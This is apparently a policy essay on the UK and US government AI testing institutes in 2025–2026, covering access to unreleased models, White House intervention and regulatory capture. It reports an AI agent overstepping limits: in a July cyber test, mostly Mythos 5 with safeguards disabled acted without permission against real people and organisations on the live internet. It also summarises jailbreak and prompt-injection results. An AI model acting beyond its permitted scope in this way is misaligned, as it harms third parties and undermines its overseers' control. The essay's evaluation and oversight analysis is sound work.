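In June 2026 the US government showed how strong this pressure can be when it did most of what an AI licensing law would allow, although Congress had passed no such law. Amazon had raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Lutnick then imposed export controls on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), which called this "effectively" a licensing regime that could reach other developers. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two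 most advanced models. Anthropic took both models down. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that officials reportedly briefed its director on what the model could do, but that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Cabinet members, White House advisers and business leaders fought over the decision instead. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. The episode is good evidence that security officials can stop a release, but not that a test would lead them to do so.

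Security departments also want things from developers that have nothing to do with safety. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The agency hacks foreign networks, so it has an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. If it also judged whether the model was too dangerous to release, it would have a reason to preserve the model's hacking ability as well as to contain it.

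A supporter could reply that a government can keep its testers separate from its buyers, and the British arrangement suggests this is possible. The UK institute works with intelligence and defence experts, but its results also reach developers and, often, the public. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The UK institute also has far more money and staff than the US centre, so its security links can't be the only reason for this difference. Britain has little of Washington's leverage, because it does not control what American companies export.

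### A narrower remit and more secrecy

Critics of the security model worry about harms that no intelligence agency would notice. A recruitment tool that marks down older applicants does not threaten national security, but it could affect more people than a chatbot that helps a few criminals. British officials reply that other parts of government deal with bias. This is only partly convincing, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of remedies but gives nobody the early access to frontier models that the institute has.

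But the institute cannot study everything, and putting the irreversible dangers first seems right. A greater worry is that officials might one day trim the list again and drop loss of control because it sounds speculative. Kyle kept it, but an American researcher defending work on it would find less support in Lutnick's statement.

Security work is also harder for outsiders to check. Kyle told the institute to test models from everywhere, but said the government would share those results with allies and could not discuss them in public. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials in Washington told the centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models, amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

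Some of this secrecy is sensible, such as secrecy about unfixed flaws. But officials can use the same label to withhold a dangerous recipe or an embarrassing score, and outsiders can't tell which. A duty to publish at least the overall conclusions would answer most of the objection, and the UK institute already does something like this voluntarily.

### Three directors and a move towards the White House

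The most serious objection is political control, and critics can point to the US centre's leadership troubles. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. Burns was out within days, and accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a department official who said the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if the department changed its mind because the White House told it to.

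Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In April, however, the department's spokesman had presented Fall as the leader "needed to ensure America leads the world" in evaluating frontier models, an unusual description of a temporary appointee. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned, also became acting director.

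Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August asking for the "specific justifications" for the departures and for the halt in reports. Khanna called the lack of a permanent director dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. The department had told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

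Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger role in the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost the job. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the centre to pause its reports.

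In November, ABC News described an arrangement for informal reporting to a White House office. An informal request is a smaller step than a transfer, and both stories depend on unnamed officials, but they describe a move in the same direction. By then, Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across government.

The White House's explanation is reasonable. An official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions. The confusion in June supports this. If Bessent, Wiles and Lutnick are going to decide what happens to a model, it would be better to have someone present who has tested it.

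The British experience offers mild encouragement to those who hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre prominence and money. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million for the UK institute three months after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, though nobody has shown that the move led to the funding. In Washington there was little sign of new money by November, apart from a two-year loan from a government technology fund that raised this year's total to about $15 million. Congress would probably have to approve a larger increase. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre in law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", its fourth name, and Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $20 million.

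That bill would also partly address the worry about politics. An administration can now shrink or sideline the centre on its own, but it would need Congress to abolish a body that Congress had created. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. All three departments also answer to the president, so a move would separate the testers from industry more than from politics.

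### The renamings against the five tests

The table applies the five tests of independence only to the changes ministers made at each renaming, and leaves out later staff moves.

| Test | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 | US, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access? | Still the developer for closed models; more testing of open ones, which needs no permission | Still the developer, by voluntary agreement | No change |
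| Who controls the published text? | The government, which keeps some results for itself and its allies | No stated change | No change, apart from the vocabulary |
| What follows a bad finding? | Advice; the minister ruled out a "barrier to market access" | Advice; the secretary promised innovators fewer limits | No change |
| Where do money and staff come from? | Taxes; a new team with the Home Office | Taxes | Taxes |
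| Whom does it answer to? | The same ministers, with closer ties to security bodies | The same department, now with a duty to speak for American technology abroad | The same department |
| Direction | Closer to the security side of the executive | Closer to developers | None |

The British renaming left the institute about as close to developers as before. It gained colleagues in defence and policing but no power over companies. The American renaming of 2025 moved the centre closer to developers, mainly because Lutnick gave it the job of defending them against foreign regulation. A body with that job would find it awkward to tell a foreign regulator that an American model is dangerous.

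The White House's involvement in 2026 is a bigger change than the new name. It brings the centre closer to the executive without making it more independent of the companies in general. The removal of Burns did make the centre somewhat more independent of Anthropic. But if hostility to the company was the reason, that is a poor kind of independence, because an administration that can keep out one developer's former staff can also be lenient with a developer it likes.

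The UK institute has moved the same way without changing its name. When it joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026, Burnham also created an AI taskforce at the centre of government to drive AI strategy and, in the Cabinet Office's words, "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The prime minister can now hear very quickly both warnings from the institute and complaints about it from developers that are considering building data centres in Britain.

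## Whether voluntary access has held up

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all given the UK institute models before release, and they do so far more readily than in early 2024. But the institute can't count on getting every new model. In September 2026, it did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, news broke that the White House had asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them.

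### The slow start in 2024

Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley Park summit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK institute test their newest models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies couldn't go through burdensome procedures in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the US institute.

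Clark's excuse was fair at the time. The institute was less than six months old, and nobody had much practice giving a government an unreleased model. By June it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by December it had tested OpenAI's o1, both before release. For those two companies, the early gaps look more like disorganisation than refusal, though bad publicity may also have helped persuade them to give access.

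Nothing about how voluntary access has worked in practice resolves Clegg's objection. If a dozen countries have institutes, a developer has good reason to work with one and ignore the rest, and an American developer will probably choose the American one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. It explained the omission by saying the release was "experimental", although the public could already use the model. The documents it published in April did not name any government tester.

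In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. The company replied that it was keeping those promises and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It did not say whether they had tested the model before or after its release, which was what the critics wanted to know.

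The Seoul text was also weaker than the letter's signatories might have liked, because companies had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments were involved in assessing risks. A developer could keep that promise by announcing that no government had seen its model. If Google broke the promise, it did so by staying silent about the testing, and the same silence would have broken it even if the institute had tested the model for a month.

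The word "experimental" is a bigger problem for anyone who wants dependable access. If a developer can offer a model to the public and still say this isn't a proper release, then the developer decides what "before release" means.

### Mythos 5.1

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again for approved partners only.

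About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute, although it had given access to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. Both Kelly and Jones said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. That can't be true if Politico was right about early 2024, but it seems to have been the first time since regular testing began.

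Anthropic explained publicly that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to "collaborate closely" with industry, including Anthropic. Neither statement explains much. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet the UK institute had been able to test it.

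One possible explanation is an accident that happened in between. On 28 July the institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, in which each had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs an agent acted without permission on the live internet, against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time, and were using a version of the model with its cyber safeguards disabled.

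After the accident, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring, eWeek reported. It would be understandable if the company hesitated to give the same testers the next version, but it did not give the accident as its reason. A general pause can't be the whole explanation, because similar American organisations reportedly did get access to Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

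On 24 September, two days after President Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations, Politico reported a simpler explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

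The stated reason was to secure the United States' own systems before developers shared the models with partners. A senior administration official told Politico that the government made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The reason makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that American power companies use, the US government would like time to fix them before anyone else has the model. It is less clear why the US should worry about a friendly government's testers, since British power companies use much of the same software and need the same warning. The accident in July showed that a test can affect real people and organisations outside it. But investigators found that it had done no real-world harm, according to eWeek, and the official did not mention the accident.

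It is harder to believe that this policy covered every frontier model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The White House would have had more reason to keep Astra from foreigners for a while than any other model, yet Jones reported that the UK institute tested it in the week of its release. Perhaps American testers had already finished with it; if not, the policy had exceptions.

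The request was for a delay, but a delay can easily leave British testers with no access before launch. The US government's voluntary framework gives it up to 30 days with a model before the developer's trusted partners receive it. If American testers take most of the time before launch, British testers get the model when everyone else does, or never if it isn't sold in Britain.

### What the two companies did

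According to Politico, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and appeared to have agreed to the request. The company declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model.

OpenAI also declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether it withheld anything. The UK institute published new results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report, but it had been testing the model since the start of the month.

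Kelly reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. The first refusal, over Mythos 5.1, is well supported, but the second is doubtful. It seems to refer to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But Politico had reported a request about new models in general, and the example of Anthropic's compliance was again Mythos 5.1. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had kept its September launches from the institute, and the article's headline was only that they "could withhold" models. Kelly may therefore have counted one refusal twice.

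*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have spoken to the company by 1 September, more than three weeks before the public heard about it. This is plausible because in June the same White House office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their cybersecurity models. The White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

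The government had also blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two best models in June, after which a polite request from the White House would have been hard to refuse. Anthropic most likely left out the UK institute because Washington wanted it to, but no public document proves this.

### The reversal

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. According to Butcher's summary, this restored British access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only the first two, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had ever withheld anything.

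Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. If the White House's policy is why the institute missed Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days from the model's launch.

The change also restored only the voluntary arrangement the UK institute had in August. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, American developers could now give Britain early access without running afoul of the administration. They could also decline to share their models. Officials had made the request privately and could easily do so again.

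Supporters of partnership can fairly say the relationship recovered quickly. Narayan lobbied, the White House relented, and nobody had to go to court. But the minister had to use up influence in Washington to regain access the institute had treated as routine, and Britain can't do that for every model.

### The record since 2025

System cards are the best source on government testing, followed by the institutes' own publications. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reported that both institutes had early access. OpenAI also showed the UK institute unpublished details of its safeguards, including the written reasoning of the models that monitored GPT-5's answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card reported that both institutes tested the model before release, and Google said it had given the UK institute early access to Gemini 3.

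In the table, "unknown" means that testing, or a detail of it, is unconfirmed. It does not mean that a developer refused.

| Developer | Model and release | Government tester | Access and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | UK institute and US centre | Before release; UK testers saw unpublished details of safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK institute | Tests of cyber abilities and safeguards; timing unknown |
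| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | UK institute | Included a version not on sale; date of first access unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK institute | In the week of release; depth unknown |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | UK institute and US centre | Before release; depth unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | Before release; a snapshot with its full written reasoning |
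| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK institute | Timing and depth unknown |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | UK institute and, apparently, US centre | UK tests in July used Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards; date of first access unknown |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute left out; similar US organisations reportedly had access | Depth unknown |
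| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK institute | Disputed whether before or after release |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | UK institute | Before release; depth unknown |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Unknown | Published weights, so anyone could test it after release |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
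| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | US centre | After release, using published weights |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US centre | After release, using published weights |

The UK institute has tested most of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them in great depth. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes tests ranging from short tasks to a multi-step simulated attack. The institute would not have this record if the developers had given it only minimal access.

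The record for other companies is much thinner. xAI's testing agreement with the US centre dates only from May 2026, ten months after Grok 4's release. Meta may share more, since it was among the companies due at the White House in August for talks about voluntary cybersecurity tests, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The Chinese companies in the table published their weights, so the US centre could test the models without asking, but too late to affect the release. Voluntary access has worked best with developers that already employed large safety teams, and less well with those where an outside test might have added more.

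### When a developer refuses

Access has failed in four ways: a developer refuses, another government intervenes, access comes too late or shows too little, or a company uses a model internally and never submits it. If Parliament required every developer doing business in Britain to give the institute its frontier models before release, and could fine those that didn't, the law would help with some of these failures much more than others.

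Such a law would deal fairly well with outright refusals like those Politico described in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and paying customers in Britain, so a large fine would hurt them. Parliament would need to define release as the moment anyone outside the company can use a model. Otherwise, developers would label every model "experimental" to avoid the law.

It would also need to account for models that nobody in Britain can buy. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty that applied to products on sale in Britain would not have covered it. A duty on the company would have, because Anthropic sells other models in Britain. A duty of that kind gives the government more leverage, but also more reason for a developer to leave the country.

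Customers may push developers to accept testing even without a law. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs the AI company ZeroDrift, predicted in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* that once one bank asks whether a model has been through federal testing, the question will appear in every supplier's security questionnaire. That would make it expensive for a developer to skip the American tests. British banks could ask for British tests, but a developer might reasonably expect them to accept the American result.

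### When another government intervenes

The British law would do little to stop the White House from blocking access. If the US government told Anthropic to withhold a model and the British government ordered the company to hand it over, Anthropic would have to break one country's rules. It would probably obey the US and pay the British fine, because its headquarters, its staff and most of its computers are under American jurisdiction and the US government can stop its exports.

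Britain could do little when the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption, but a source told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Two weeks later, Washington first eased the block for some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

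The missing Mythos 5.1 test, the most dramatic failure so far, is poor evidence that Britain needs a law. If Anthropic was following the White House's wishes, a legal duty to share the model would have put the company in a worse position without getting the model to London. Britain would have done better with a firm promise from the US government to give British testers access, which the memorandum between the two governments does not contain. A British law might have helped in the negotiations, since Narayan could have told the White House that American companies faced fines, but the White House might equally have taken that as a provocation.

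### When access comes late or shows too little

A law could do the most good here. Parliament could require developers to provide the final version of a model as well as an early snapshot, a copy with reduced safeguards, the model's full written reasoning, and a minimum number of weeks for testing. Developers have already provided most of these voluntarily to one institute or another, so it would be hard for them to argue that the requirements are impossible to meet.

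What testers can see currently varies by company. In the UK institute's sabotage study, for example, they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. A common rule would make the results much easier to compare.

Deciding which version to test is the difficult part. Developers change their models constantly and often test different versions on different users (A/B testing). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked the White House to let them continue this during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is reasonable, because no institute could examine every small variation. But a British law would have to specify how much a model can change before it needs a new test. Otherwise, the institute could spend a month testing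 a version that few people ever use.

A law would do less to secure the informal hints from engineers that supporters of partnership value.

### When a model never leaves the company

All of these arrangements are designed for models that the developer will release. A model that a company keeps for its own staff has no launch date, and the voluntary agreements give the company no obvious reason to contact the testers.

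Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers unreleased models, argues that a catastrophe caused by a model's own misbehaviour would be more likely to arise from use inside the company than from customers' use. Anthropic has its own review process before it deploys a model internally. It deserves credit for publishing this analysis, but if the analysis is right, institutes that concentrate on the weeks before a public launch may be giving too little attention to internal use.

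A British access law could solve only part of this problem. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require it to notify the institute before its British staff start using a powerful new model. Parliament could impose a similar requirement on the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. But if a company trains a model in the United States and lets only its American employees use it, a British inspector has very little to inspect, and the institute might not even know the model exists. An American law along the lines of the draft SAFE AI Act could cover such a model.

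## Whether reliance on goodwill softens what institutes say

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute relies on "the goodwill of frontier labs", and it risks that goodwill most when it has something embarrassing to report. There is no public evidence that a developer has ever threatened to cut off an institute over a critical report. But a developer would rarely need to, because the people writing the report can see the risk.

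### How a report softens without a threat

An official drafting a report in November may know that the same developer will have another model ready in February. The official can write that testers got past the safeguards "routinely" or "in a number of cases", put the worst result in the summary or on page 30, and delay publication until the developer has finished a repair. Each choice is easy to defend. The developer usually sees the findings before the public does, but it may never have asked for any of these choices.

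The official may even be right to be careful, because if the institute lost access, flaws it would have found would stay in the next model. The pressure therefore affects conscientious officials as well as timid ones.

Relying on a developer's goodwill can give an institute a reason to soften its criticism. Suppose an institute expects to help a developer fix 24 serious flaws over the next two years. It has written a critical report, and its director thinks there is a 20% chance that publishing it would end the institute's access for the whole two years. Publishing would then reduce the expected number of flaws fixed by 20% of 24, or 4.8.

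Suppose the full report would also create public pressure that makes the developer fix five flaws it would otherwise have left alone. Publishing is then just worthwhile, because 5 is more than the expected loss of 4.8. The director could instead publish a gentler version that would get only two extra flaws fixed but carry only a 5% chance of losing access, an expected loss of 1.2 flaws. The full report gives a net gain of 0.2 flaws fixed and the gentler one 0.8, so a director who cares only about safety would choose the gentler one.

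The calculation changes if a law guarantees access, because the institute no longer risks losing it. The risk also falls if withdrawing access would hurt the developer, for example because its customers insist on government testing. Suppose it fell to 5% for the full report and 1% for the gentle one.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Net gain from the full report | Net gain from the gentle report |
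|---|---|---|
| Access depends on goodwill | 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 flaws | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 flaws |
| Withdrawal also costs the developer | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 flaws | 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 flaws |
| The law guarantees access | 5 flaws | 2 flaws |

The full report does better in both of the other arrangements. The last row assumes that a developer under a legal duty would help testers as much as before, which supporters of partnership doubt.

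The result also depends on how long the institute would be shut out. The interruption over Mythos 5.1 seems to have lasted at least 40 days. At one flaw a month, the institute would miss about 1.3 flaws in that time, so a 20% chance of such an interruption means an expected loss of less than 0.3 flaws. A director who expected such a short absence would publish the full report. But the interruption probably came from Washington rather than from an offended developer, so it is a poor guide to how long a developer would stay offended.

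### What research on regulators has found

Economists and criminologists have studied similar problems for decades, mostly in bodies with legal powers. The classic account of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees, is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a favourable rule is worth a great deal to each of a few firms but costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries and tighter where lorries were a greater threat to the railways.

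Stigler's theory of regulatory capture doesn't fit the institutes well. The firms he described wanted to use the state's power to keep out competitors or hold up prices, and the institutes have no such power. A developer can get free expert testing from them, which it can mention in its system card. If Parliament let the UK institute license models, developers would have much more reason to capture it, which is a problem for people who see legal powers as the solution.

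Research on social distance is closer to the worry about goodwill. The sociologist Donald Black proposed that people use the law more readily against strangers than against those they know well. The criminologists Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite applied this idea to business regulation in *Of Manners Gentle* (1986). They studied 96 Australian agencies, from national to local, interviewing senior officials and comparing how often the agencies prosecuted or used other formal penalties. Agencies tended to punish less when they dealt with a few firms in a single industry and when the same inspectors often met the same firms.

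The AI institutes are at the far end of that scale. They deal mainly with a handful of companies in one industry, and their researchers sometimes write papers with the companies' researchers.

However, Grabosky and Braithwaite found a correlation, so closeness may not have caused the leniency. An inspector who visits a firm every month may catch problems while they are small, leaving fewer offences to prosecute. The study also measured penalties rather than honesty, and an agency that is slow to prosecute can still write blunt reports. Some of the agencies with the greatest powers hardly ever used them, so legal powers alone may not make a close regulator tough.

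Braithwaite later developed the argument with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that the repeated dealings that let a regulator and a firm cooperate also make capture easier. To keep the cooperation but reduce the risk of capture, they proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. An AI version might let a few vetted outsiders read an institute's unedited findings and compare them with the published report.

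The most convincing test of dependence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers took 473 plants and gave a random selection of them randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit for particulates, and the plants then cut their pollution.

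The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they could be fairly sure the new rules caused the change. But they changed several rules at once, and the auditors needed the factories' money, whereas taxpayers fund the AI institutes.

Stock analysts are a better match because they needed information from companies. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto found in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006) that analysts who recommended a company's shares went on to forecast its earnings more accurately, compared with their rivals, than analysts who had been negative. This suggests that managers rewarded friendly analysts with private information. The advantage disappeared after an American rule of 2000 stopped companies from giving important news to selected analysts. An institute that wants early access to a model is in a similar position, although it reports to ministers rather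 than investors.

Taken together, these studies make softening likely enough to be worth checking for. They can't show that it has happened at either institute.

### What the US centre publishes about Chinese and American models

The US centre's reports on Chinese models are detailed and often harsh. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. It reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

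Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The 8% figure describes how well American safeguards resist one common technique. The UK institute's testers try much harder, and they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Both findings can be true, but someone who read only the American one would probably think better of the American companies.

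Later reports were more balanced. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones but found it cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. The centre had committed to a set of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones that DeepSeek did well on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese models with published weights. The centre's scientists don't appear to be twisting results to flatter American firms.

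The choice of subjects is more lopsided. Since September 2025 the centre has published on at least six Chinese models or families of models, including in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. NIST's running list has no comparable report on an American model since the joint British and American tests of late 2024. The reports on Chinese models include American ones only as the standard of comparison. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), so most of its evaluations have not been published.

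The goodwill theory predicts this pattern. The centre can download a Chinese model with published weights and has no relationship with the developer to protect, whereas it needs OpenAI and Anthropic to keep sending it models. But the administration also told the centre, in its AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so an official who simply followed instructions would have produced much the same list.

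OpenAI's gpt-oss helps a little to separate the two explanations. OpenAI published the model's weights, so the centre could have reported on it without asking permission. The centre did test gpt-oss, but only as one of the American models in the DeepSeek comparison. A lack of permission can't explain why the centre never published a separate report on gpt-oss. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI, or nobody may have asked for a report.

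### The 2026 halt in publishing

White House officials paused the centre's public reports in June 2026, intending the pause to last while agencies carried out the new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

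On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the centre's public work on Chinese models in particular.

Three weeks later, the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2. On 23 July it published the joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and it later added an item on another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, released in August. In November ABC News reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That claim was too broad, because reports on Chinese models had resumed within six weeks and the centre had also published technical guidance. The public still lacks assessments of new American models, as it did before June.

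NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what the centre will and won't publish. In the assessment, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks, but did not report how well the American safeguards worked.

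This may be innocent, because the institutes wanted to measure the most each model could do, and testing safeguards is a separate job. But the public learned about a weakness in the Chinese product and only about the strength of the American ones.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The officials' decision to stop the reports is weak evidence of deference to industry, because OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger centre the week before. A company that wanted the centre to keep quiet would have had little reason to ask for this, although it might have expected a stronger partner to be friendlier than a new regulator.

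### What the UK institute has published

The UK institute publishes much more about the companies it depends on. In a July 2026 analysis of models with published weights, the AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for some of the largest jumps in cyber-attack ability it had observed. It warned that models without the same safeguards might soon catch up.

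On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The tests ran with the models' safeguards off and no one defending the network. The institute published this within weeks of the newer model's launch, whereas one afraid of upsetting OpenAI might have withheld the result or waited until that model was out of date.

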